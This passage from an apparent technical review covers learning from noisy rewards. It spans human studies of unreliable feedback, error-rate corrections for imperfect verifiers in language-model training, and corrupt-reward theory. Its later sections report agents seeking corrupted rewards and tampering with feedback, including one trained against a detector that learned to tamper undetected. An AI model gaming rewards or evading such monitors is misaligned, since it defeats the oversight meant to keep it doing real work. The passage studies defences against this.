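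The instructions may explain why the two studies disagree. Fang and Piray told people about the bird and the wind, while Pulcu and Browning didn't mention that there were two kinds of uncertainty. Pulcu and Browning also point out that earlier studies in which people discounted noise had made the noise easy to recognize. One study displayed the amount of noise on screen. In another, real changes averaged 100 points, while the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10. People seem able to discount noise when they know what it is, but often can't identify it from the rewards alone.

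Piray and Daw suggested that anxious people underestimate noise and so take bad luck as a sign of change. Fang and Piray's results give this limited support. People who learned faster under noise had higher anxiety and depression scores than those who learned more slowly under volatility. But across the whole sample, those scores had no clear relationship with how people responded to noise.

### Scaled prediction errors and dopamine

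A learner can also discount noisy rewards by shrinking the prediction error before applying the gain. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* gives a version of this rule:

change in estimate = gain × (observed reward − estimate) / s

Here s is the learner's running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. A reward 10 points above expectation counts as 2 if s is 5, but as about 0.67 if s is 15. Dividing by s is a milder discount than the Kalman gain, which depends on the variance. Tripling the standard deviation multiplies λ by nine, and when λ is already large, the Kalman gain falls almost ninefold. Dividing by the standard deviation also generally worked best in Seitzer and colleagues' neural networks.

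In *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans*, Diederen and Schultz (2015) asked people to predict rewards drawn from distributions with different standard deviations. People's learning rates fell over successive trials, and they scaled their prediction errors to the variability of the rewards. Those who scaled more performed more evenly across the distributions. Scaling was closely related to how accurately people predicted the average reward, although this correlation doesn't prove that scaling caused the better predictions.

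Brain scans show a similar pattern in regions associated with dopamine, a chemical messenger whose release tracks prediction errors. *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Spencer and colleagues, 2016) found that activity in the midbrain and the ventral striatum rose more steeply with the prediction error when rewards varied less. In the midbrain, this adjustment took time to develop. The scans measure blood oxygen, so they can't show that dopamine is responsible. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues, 2017) tested dopamine's role by comparing a drug that acts on the dopamine system with a placebo, and concluded that dopamine influences this adjustment.

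### Feedback from sources that sometimes lie

People are sometimes told how reliable a reward is instead of having to work it out. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, had 204 people choose between pairs of slot machines, one paying off 75% of the time and the other 25%. The players never saw the true outcome of a choice. Instead, a computerized source reported it, sometimes falsely. Star ratings showed how often each source was accurate, and the researchers quizzed players on the ratings beforehand. Players earned a bonus based on the true outcomes.

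Bayes' rule gives the right response to each source. Suppose a player starts out considering every payoff rate equally likely, for an average of 0.50, and a source then reports a reward. The table shows the player's ideal new estimate, alongside how strongly feedback affected real players' choices:

| Source | Tells the truth | Ideal estimate after one reported reward | Measured effect on repeating a choice (log-odds) |
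|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | 100% | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 2 stars | 75% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 1 star | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last column compares how likely players were to repeat a choice after a reported reward and after a reported non-reward. Players gave more weight to more reliable sources, but they should have ignored the one-star source, because its reports are no better than coin flips. They were still about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a reward than after it reported a non-reward. This made their choices less accurate.

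The players knew that the one-star source lied half the time, but nobody had told them that this made its reports worthless. According to a Bayesian model fitted to their choices, they treated the source as truthful about 58% of the time. In an earlier study of 104 people, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found no sign of learning from a source that was truthful half the time. Those players saw one pair of machines at a time instead of three, which may have made worthless feedback easier to ignore.

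The players also learned too much from the source that always told the truth, compared with Bayesian players that Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated and measured in the same way. The truthful source had an especially strong effect when a less reliable source had just reported on the same pair of machines. The researchers suggest that credible feedback stands out more against unreliable feedback.

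Players gave extra weight to reports that were likely to be true, given how often the machine paid off. If a machine pays off 75% of the time, a report of a reward from the two-star source is true 90% of the time, but a report of no reward is true only half the time. A Bayesian player also takes this into account, but real players did so more strongly than any of the simulated ones. A player with a wrong belief about a machine may therefore dismiss accurate reports as lies.

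For the two unreliable sources, only reported rewards had a measurable effect on learning. Vidal-Perez and colleagues had expected doubtful feedback to increase people's preference for good news, but their evidence is mixed. In the main study, the gap between learning from good and bad news was about the same for all three sources, and was larger for the unreliable ones only as a share of total learning. A reviewer objected that this share can rise just because total learning is lower. A habit of repeating earlier choices can also look like a preference for good news. In its assessment of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, the journal called the main findings compelling but asked for more work on the preference for good news.

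How far these players were from Bayesian learning depends on which Bayesian model they are compared with. A simple learning rule with a separate strength for each source fitted 71% of players better than a Bayesian model that used the stated reliabilities. When the Bayesian model could use values other than the stated ones for the unreliable sources, the simple rule fitted 54% of players better, which is not clearly different from an even split. Another reviewer argued that a richer Bayesian model might do better still.

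These sources gave false reports at random, but real sources are often biased in one direction. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs* (Vidal-Perez and Dolan, 2025), 200 people first learned which sources gave overly favorable or unfavorable reports, then used all the sources to learn about slot machines. They could tell the sources apart and corrected for their biases, but not enough. After dealing with biased sources, they also mistook unbiased ones for biased.

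## Can known error rates be corrected?

The slot-machine players knew how often each source lied, so they could have corrected the reports instead of only giving some of them less weight. Someone who knows a source's error rates can use its reports to calculate what a truthful source would have reported on average. Engineers make the same correction for the verifiers that score language models, but it changes the training less than one might expect.

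### From error rates to a corrected reward

We can model a verifier as a channel that takes in the true reward and outputs an observed reward, which is sometimes flipped. For yes-or-no rewards, two numbers describe the channel. The false positive rate, ρ₀, is the chance that an incorrect response passes, and the false negative rate, ρ₁, is the chance that a correct response fails. The model assumes both rates are the same for every response, so it covers only random error.

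An incorrect response has an average observed reward of ρ₀, and a correct one has an average of 1 − ρ₁. One formula gives both averages:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₀ + J r*, where J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

J, also called Youden's index, is the gap between the two averages. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Solving the formula for r* gives the correction used earlier for the dirt sensor:

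corrected reward = (r̃ − ρ₀) / J

If ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.3, J is 0.6. A pass becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and a fail becomes −0.1 / 0.6 ≈ −0.17.

| Response | Chance of passing | Average corrected reward | Variance before correction | Variance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Incorrect | 10% | 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

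The corrected reward is now right on average, but dividing it by J also divides its variance by J², which makes the variance very large when the verifier is very poor. If ρ₀ is 0.4 and ρ₁ is 0.5, a pass becomes 6, a fail becomes −4, and the variance for a correct response rises from 0.25 to 25.

The correction doesn't make a single verdict more informative. In the first example, it widens the gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect responses from 0.6 to 1, but it widens the scatter around each average by the same factor.

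### Rewards with more than two values

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, took this correction from research on mislabeled training data and extended it to rewards with several values. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true value produces each observed value. Say the dirt sensor has three readings:

| True state of the room | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 |
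|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty (0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half clean (1) | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Clean (2) | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The corrected values have to average to the true value in every row. A reading of 0 can stay at 0. A reading of 1 has to become about 0.67 and a reading of 2 about 2.33, because 80% of 0.67 plus 20% of 2.33 is 1, and 20% of 0.67 plus 80% of 2.33 is 2. In matrix notation, the corrected values are C⁻¹R, where C is the confusion matrix and R lists the true values. C has an inverse only if its determinant, which is J when there are two reward values, isn't zero.

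Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating the value of each action in each state, still converges to the right values when it uses corrected rewards. Learning takes more data, however, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/det(C)², which is about 2.8 when J is 0.6. For continuous rewards, they divide the range into intervals and treat each one as a separate value. Narrower intervals reduce rounding but increase the number of error rates to estimate, which is 90 for ten intervals.

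### Two corrections for language models

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* presents two corrections for RLVR. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r̃ with (r̃ − ρ₀) / J.

The forward correction leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the update direction, ∇ log π, by a weight. The weight is ρ₁ for a pass and ρ₁ − 1 for a fail, so 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. The average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for correct responses and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, or −J, for incorrect ones. On average, the updates therefore push down only incorrect responses, which makes correct ones more likely. The forward correction doesn't divide by J or need ρ₀, which can be hard to estimate.

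### The uncorrected gradient already has the right direction

The researchers introduced these corrections because they thought that using the observed reward biases the gradient and trains the policy on the verifier's mistakes. When the errors are random, though, the bias changes only the gradient's length.

The reason is that ∇ log π averages zero over the policy's own responses. Probabilities always sum to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. A reward that is the same for every response therefore has no effect on average. Putting the channel formula into the policy gradient gives:

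E[r̃ ∇ log π] = ρ₀ E[∇ log π] + J E[r* ∇ log π] = J E[r* ∇ log π]

The false positives contribute only a constant, which drops out and leaves the clean gradient multiplied by J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Noise-corrected GRPO* for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

For a concrete case, take a policy with one adjustable number, θ, that gives a correct response half the time. Let ∇ log π be 0.5 for a correct response and −0.5 for an incorrect one. With a step size of 1 and the same error rates as before, the average updates are:

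| Training signal | Average for a correct response | Average for an incorrect response | Average change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Observed reward | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Backward correction | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Forward correction | 0 | −0.6 | 0.15 |

The forward correction gives the same average update as no correction. Its weights are the observed reward minus the constant (1 − ρ₁), and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix.

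The argument holds only if J is above zero, because a negative J would reverse the direction. The errors must also be random. Suppose that wrong responses with a confident opening phrase pass 60% of the time, while other wrong responses pass 5% of the time. If one wrong response in eleven uses the phrase, the overall false positive rate is 10%. After correction with a ρ₀ of 0.1 and a J of 0.6, wrong responses with the phrase average a reward of 0.83 and the others average −0.08, so training still reinforces the phrase. In such cases, the researchers recommend also improving the verifier or modeling how its errors vary between responses.

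### What a correction can still change

The backward correction multiplies the length of each update by 1/J, as a larger step size would. Some optimizers, including AdamW, which the appendix's training runs use, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, and this cancels most of any constant rescaling.

Subtracting a constant from the reward can reduce the variance of individual updates without changing their average, which is why policy gradient methods use a baseline. The forward correction amounts to a baseline of 1 − ρ₁, the average score of a correct response. In the example with θ, the variance of a single update is 0.078 with the observed reward and 0.060 with the forward correction. A baseline equal to the average observed reward, 0.4, lowers it to 0.038 without requiring the error rates. The two baselines are equal only when the policy is always right.

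Correction also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, a term with coefficient β that many trainers add to keep the policy close to where it started. Noise multiplies the reward part of the gradient by J but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as raising β to β/J. In the simplest version of this trade-off, the best policy multiplies its starting odds of a correct response by e^(J/β). If a model starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.5, it ends at about 65% with a perfect verifier and 45% when J is 0.6. Either the backward correction or multiplying β by J restores the 65%. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that in GRPO with a fixed β, noise similarly lowers the accuracy at which training settles, although it stays above the starting accuracy.

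Error rates can also differ between subjects. Suppose a verifier has a J of 0.9 on arithmetic and 0.3 on geometry. Without correction, arithmetic has three times as much influence on training as geometry. Correcting each subject with its own rates gives them equal influence, but using the same pair of rates for both leaves the imbalance unchanged. Equal influence isn't always better, since the uncorrected gradient already gives less weight to the subject where the verifier is less reliable.

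Correction matters more when the learner can decide how many rewards it gets. Suppose the cleaning robot receives a yes-or-no verdict every minute until it returns to its dock. With a false positive rate ρ₀ of 10%, each minute in a dirty room earns 0.1 on average, so the robot gains by staying out longer without cleaning. Subtracting ρ₀ from each reward removes that incentive. A language model that gets one verdict per response doesn't have this problem, but a program playing a video game may.

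Wang and colleagues tested their correction on five Atari games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Correction raised average scores by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. In some of their experiments, the agent did better with corrected rewards than with true ones, and they suggest that the extra noise made it explore more.

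### Why group normalization cancels the correction

The normalization in ordinary GRPO undoes any correction made beforehand, just as it undoes halving the scores. The backward correction changes four responses' scores from 1, 0, 0 and 1 to 1.5, −0.17, −0.17 and 1.5. The corrected scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so the advantages are still +1, −1, −1 and +1.

Subtracting the group mean is enough to cancel the forward correction, because its weights differ from the observed rewards only by a constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* therefore replaces GRPO's normalization. The backward correction uses the average reward of the other responses in the group as its baseline, while the forward correction has no group baseline by default. Both divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard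 deviation.

As a result, the corrected runs differ from ordinary GRPO in more than the correction. If every response in a group fails, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from that group, but the forward correction makes all those responses less likely.

El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or estimate what the standard deviation would be without errors. To estimate it, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part caused by the verifier's errors. When half the responses are correct in the running example, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67, and the verifier's errors account for 0.42 of it. That leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards. In a small group, the estimated variance can be negative, so they set a minimum.

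Estimating the true standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. By the paper's formula, noise shrinks the ordinary GRPO gradient to 61% of its clean length when the model solves a prompt half the time, 39% when it solves the prompt 5% of the time, and 28% when it solves it 95% of the time. Noise therefore shifts training towards prompts of medium difficulty, and this adjustment shifts it back.

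### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate error rates is to run the verifier on responses whose correctness is known. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training problems, kept half of the answers correct, and spoiled the rest by changing numbers or inserting bugs into code. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this gave 747 answers of each kind, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. Spoiled answers may be easier or harder to catch than a model's own mistakes, so the measured false positive rate may differ from the rate during training.

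Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates without outside labels by comparing repeated observations of the same action in the same state. This requires the true reward to be the same each time, because otherwise the learner can't tell a changing reward from a noisy observation.

Another method is to let rejected answers appeal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a rule-based program checks every answer, and a small language model called TinyV rechecks a random 10% of the rejections. Say the program accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and TinyV overturns 12 of the 60 rejections that it rechecks. Scaling up from 10% gives an estimated 120 false negatives among the 600 rejections, so:

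ρ₁ = 120 / (120 + 400) ≈ 0.23

The denominator of ρ₁ is the estimated number of correct answers, including those the program accepted. Leaving out the accepted answers would make ρ₁ equal 1. The researchers re-estimate ρ₁ at every training step and smooth the estimates, because it can change as the policy changes.

The appeal method assumes that the program never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. The first assumption held in a check of 500 responses to competition math problems, where the rule-based program produced no false positives and 52 false negatives. But in the same check, a language model used as a verifier accepted 168 wrong answers. If a model like that handles the appeals, it will count some wrong answers as false negatives, and the estimate of ρ₁ will be too high.

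Poor estimates of the error rates often do little harm, because an error in J only rescales the updates and an error in ρ₀ only adds a constant. Correction often does little good for the same reason. In tests with wrong rates, the forward correction scored about the same across the range tried, but the backward correction got worse when the rates were overestimated. For example, if the true rates are 10% and 20%, estimates of 20% and 30% make every update 1.4 times as long as it should be.

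### Results with artificial errors

El Mansouri and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they used Dr. GRPO both with and without correction. They trained two small models on GSM8K and flipped verdicts at known rates. The table shows the final accuracy in percent:

| ρ₀ and ρ₁ | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
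|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 74.3 | n/a | 65.7 | n/a |
| 5% and 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20% and 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Correction helped in all ten comparisons. It also improved three larger models by 0.5 to 6.7 points on a harder set of math problems. But Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the ρ₀ term cancels and the correction only multiplies the advantages by 1/J, which ranges from 1.25 in the mildest case to 10 in the most severe. Using larger rewards might have worked as well. A run with larger rewards and no errors would have shown how much of the gain came from reward size alone.

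Three of the corrected Llama runs beat the run without errors, one by more than 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which helps the model generalize. The gains could also be due to chance, since the corrected gradient equals the clean one on average.

El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with ordinary GRPO give an idea of how much chance affects the results. According to their own analysis, correcting the reward without adjusting the standard deviation should have no effect, but in three comparisons it changed accuracy by −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points. They take the 3.7-point drop as confirmation that both parts of their method are necessary, although their analysis does not predict a loss. The full method beat uncorrected GRPO by between 2 and 3 points in the same comparisons, which is less than the unexplained 3.7-point drop.

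*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that, with error rates of 10% and 20%, both corrections brought models close to the results of training on true rewards. Uncorrected training also damaged unrelated abilities. On a school science test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the corrected versions stayed at about 74%. A gradient with the right direction and 70% of its proper length shouldn't cause so much damage, so something else probably went wrong in the uncorrected run. Removing the group normalization may have prevented it in the corrected runs.

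The researchers also made the false negative rate depend on the format of the answer, with a rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The model's average score on six math tests was 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training without a correction, but 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Both corrections assume that the error rates don't depend on the format, so they can't have removed the format-dependent errors. This also suggests that the other changes in the algorithm contributed to the gain. Training on the noisy rewards with those changes but no correction would have shown how much of the gain came from the changes and how much from the corrections.

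### Results with real verifiers

With real verifier errors, the gains were smaller. The paper on the appeal method compared four models trained with the rule-based program alone and with the program plus appeals and the forward correction. The additions raised average scores on the six tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points, with the largest model rising from 41.1% to 43.1%. When each model had eight attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer, two of the four did slightly worse with the correction. Using appeals to change the rewards, without the forward correction, gave lower average scores than the program alone for three of the four models.

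El Mansouri and colleagues replaced the artificial errors with reward models and converted their scores to passes and fails. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong math answers but rejected 39% of right ones. With Dr. GRPO, correcting for the reward model's errors raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% on GSM8K and Qwen3-0.6B from 70.9% to 73.2%. On programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, and correction added only 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

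Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the backward correction to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Few desktop programs report whether a task has succeeded, so a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged the final screenshot. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates separately on macOS, Windows and Linux. They then trained an existing agent, UI-TARS, with PPO, and measured the percentage of tasks it completed on three benchmarks:

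| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One agent for all systems, uncorrected | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate agents, uncorrected | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Correction helped in all six comparisons, but it added 1.4 to 8.5 points for agents trained on one system each and only 1.4 to 2.0 for a shared agent trained on all three. The larger gains for the separate agents are surprising. Each of them sees only one pair of error rates, so correction should do little more than rescale its rewards, while the shared agent sees three different pairs, so correction can change how much each system counts.

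Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this kind of rescaling doesn't change the direction of the policy gradient on average, but note that it can affect PPO's stability. Their agent also has a mild version of the cleaning robot's problem with the dock. The final reward shrinks with the number of steps, so a false positive is worth more if the agent gives up early. Subtracting ρ₀ removes the incentive to do so. Sumyk and Kosovan give no error bars, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

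## Can a learner tell from the rewards alone which are false?

The corrections for known error rates assume random errors, which vary between repeated observations. But suppose the cleaning robot finds a room where the sensor returns the maximum score on every visit. The room may be spotless, or the sensor may always fail there, and repeated readings would be the same either way.

### Rewards that are false in particular places

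Everitt and colleagues call their formal model of such errors a corrupt reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The corrupt version adds a corruption function, C, which turns the true reward of a state s into the observed one:

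r̃(s) = C_s(r*(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most rooms, C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. In the shower that short-circuits the robot's sensor, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

In this model, each error is tied to a state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) instead consider an adversary that has a fixed probability of replacing each reward. If that probability is small, most of the rewards observed in any one state will be uncorrupted.

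Everitt and colleagues measure a learner's success by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards and follows the best policy. Worst-case regret is the largest regret the learner could have in any world considered possible.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the robot can spend its time in the shower or the kitchen, and that it knows nothing about how its sensor fails. Two of the possible worlds look like this:

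| Room | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensor works in world A and reverses every reading in world B. The robot gets the same readings in both, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − p in world A and p in world B. The larger of these is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when the robot spends half its time in the shower.

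Everitt and colleagues extend this argument to any number of states in their no-free-lunch theorem. Every world has a counterpart in which each true reward r* becomes 1 − r* and the corruption function changes so that the readings stay the same. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

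As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem is unsurprising, because allowing every possible corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. It still means that a learner must assume something about the errors, and that this assumption can't come from the rewards.

In the shower and the boat race, observed rewards are far from the true ones. Instead of assuming that the two are always close, Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that the designers may have made certain other states safe.

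### Why a Bayesian learner can still fail

A learner that maximizes observed reward will head for the shower. A Bayesian learner seems safer. It assigns a probability to each possible world, treats every reading as evidence about the true rewards, and picks the policy with the highest expected true reward, so by its own calculation it gains nothing from fooling its sensor.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this learner can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that aren't guaranteed to be safe. This holds even in an easy environment, where the robot can reach any room and stay there for any length of time, and many rooms have high true rewards.

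Suppose there are ten rooms with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the robot knows that at most two readings are false. After visiting every room, it settles on the one its beliefs favor. This might be the room with a reading of 0.9, because the robot doubts perfect scores. But the readings also fit a world in which that room is worth 0.1 and the room with a reading of 0.1 is worth 1.0. In that world, the robot loses 0.9 per step forever. More visits don't help, because they repeat the same readings. With 100 rooms, the loss could be 0.99 per step.

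This result describes the worst case. If such worlds are as rare as the robot believes, it will do well on average. But even a few false rewards can have a large effect, because a learner seeks out high readings. If one room in 100 has a sensor stuck at 1.0 and no accurate sensor reads above 0.99, a robot that follows the readings will spend all its time in that room.

### Learning about a room from somewhere else

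The Bayesian learner fails because it can observe a room's reward only while it is in that room. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the learner can also observe the rewards of other states. The robot might stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether the shower is a good place to be. Each observation consists of a state and an observed reward for it, or a blank if the robot can't see that reward from where it is.

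A corrupt state can now falsify everything the robot observes while it is there, but it can't affect what the robot observes elsewhere. The robot can work out every true reward if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- It can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- It can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition allows a majority vote. Suppose at most two rooms are corrupt, and the robot can observe the shower's reward from five:

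| Where the robot is | Reward it observes for the shower |
|---|---|
| Shower | 1.0 |
| Attic | 1.0 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 0.2 |
| Study | 0.2 |

Suppose an agent observes the shower's reward from five rooms, at most two of which are corrupt. If it sees 0.2 from three rooms and 1.0 from the other two, the true reward must be 0.2, because a true reward of 1.0 would mean that three rooms were corrupt. With only four rooms, split two and two, either value could be right.

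Fewer observations are sometimes enough. Say there are only two rooms, at most one of them corrupt, and from both rooms the robot observes a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. If either observed reward were false, both rooms would be corrupt, so both rewards must be true. If the robot could observe each room's reward only from inside that room, the same observations would rule out only one of the four possible pairs of true rewards.

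Under either condition, the average regret of the same Bayesian learner falls to zero over time. The proof gives little indication of how long this takes. In the proof, the robot wanders at random until it has made every observation, and the upper limit on the expected time grows extremely fast. For 100 states, four actions and journeys of up to ten steps on average, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps.

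Both conditions also depend on facts that the robot can't check. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a safe state where the robot is back in the lab and its designers have made practically certain that the rewards are right. Designers may be able to do this for a sensor, but it is harder for a person's judgment. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), it seems impossible to put people in a state where their feedback fully reflects what they truly want.

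The majority vote requires a reliable limit on how many observers are wrong. The errors don't have to be independent, but shared faults make such a limit hard to justify. If five observers give yes-or-no verdicts and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time when their errors are independent. When their errors all come from the same faulty sensor, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If every observer is wrong in the same way, the robot can't tell this from a world in which they are all right.

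### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned decoupled feedback into a practical training method. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent takes one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and trains only on that score.

Suppose the supervisor gives tidying a score of 1 and pressing a certain button a score of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the robot receives next. The robot currently picks each action half the time:

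| Action | True score | Average score if the robot asks about the action it takes | Average score if it draws the two actions independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With independent draws, the robot still presses the button half the time, so every score is 5 points too high on average. Adding the same bonus to every action doesn't change the average policy gradient, and tidying keeps its 1-point lead.

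The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every score. If pressing the button made the supervisor praise button-pressing in particular, training would reinforce button-pressing. The supervisor must also judge the long-term consequences of an action, because the method uses only the score for the current step.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback was stored in the positions of movable blocks, so the agent could falsify the feedback by pushing the blocks.

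| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of single actions, so the agent gained nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later. Independent draws reduced tampering further. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tested only whether the agent would corrupt feedback from a judge assumed to be good.

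The detector's failure shows a risk in learning to recognize false rewards from examples. When Uesato and colleagues tested it on an agent it hadn't been trained on, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Choosing at random among high readings

When the robot has no second source, it can limit the damage by settling for a high reading instead of seeking the highest. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The robot visits every room and lists those with an observed reward of at least δ. It then picks one of these at random, regardless of how far its reward exceeds δ, and stays there.

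Suppose there are n rooms, of which at most q are corrupt. Also suppose that good rooms are common enough for at least (1 − δ)n rooms to reach the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt room is then at most q / ((1 − δ)n). In the worst case, a corrupt room is worth 0 and an honest one is worth exactly δ, so:

expected true reward ≥ δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n))

With one corrupt room in 100, the guarantee depends on the threshold as follows:

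| Threshold (δ) | Fewest rooms on the list | Greatest chance of a corrupt room | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 20% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

A low threshold lets in mediocre rooms, while a high one leaves too few honest rooms to dilute the corrupt one. To find the best threshold, write f for the corrupt share, q/n, and x for 1 − δ. The guarantee becomes 1 + f − (x + f/x), which is largest when x = √f. The regret is then at most:

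1 − (1 − √f)²

For f = 0.01, the best threshold is 0.9 and the regret is at most 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. For f = 0.001, the example Everitt and colleagues give, the regret is at most about 0.06. These figures are averages over the robot's random choice, and a robot that picks the corrupt room stays there permanently.

Choosing random actions doesn't offer the same protection. If one door leads to an honest room and 99 doors lead to the corrupt one, a robot that tries doors at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt room. Quantilisation picks at random between the two rooms, not among the doors, so the robot has an even chance of ending up in the honest room.

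The bound depends on good states being common. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and most other tiles 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. Quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77 with four goal tiles, 0.50 with two and 0.05 with one. Choosing equally often between the corrupt tile and a single goal tile should average 0.45, so the shortage of goals explains only part of the drop to 0.05.

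A robot usually can't earn rewards by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies instead. Picking at random from the high-scoring policies isn't enough, because many may get their rewards from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states, but they consider it impractical because it requires evaluating every policy. They are more hopeful about cases like the boat race. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so a threshold 20% below the top score would probably include many policies that win.

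### Looking for rewards that don't fit their surroundings

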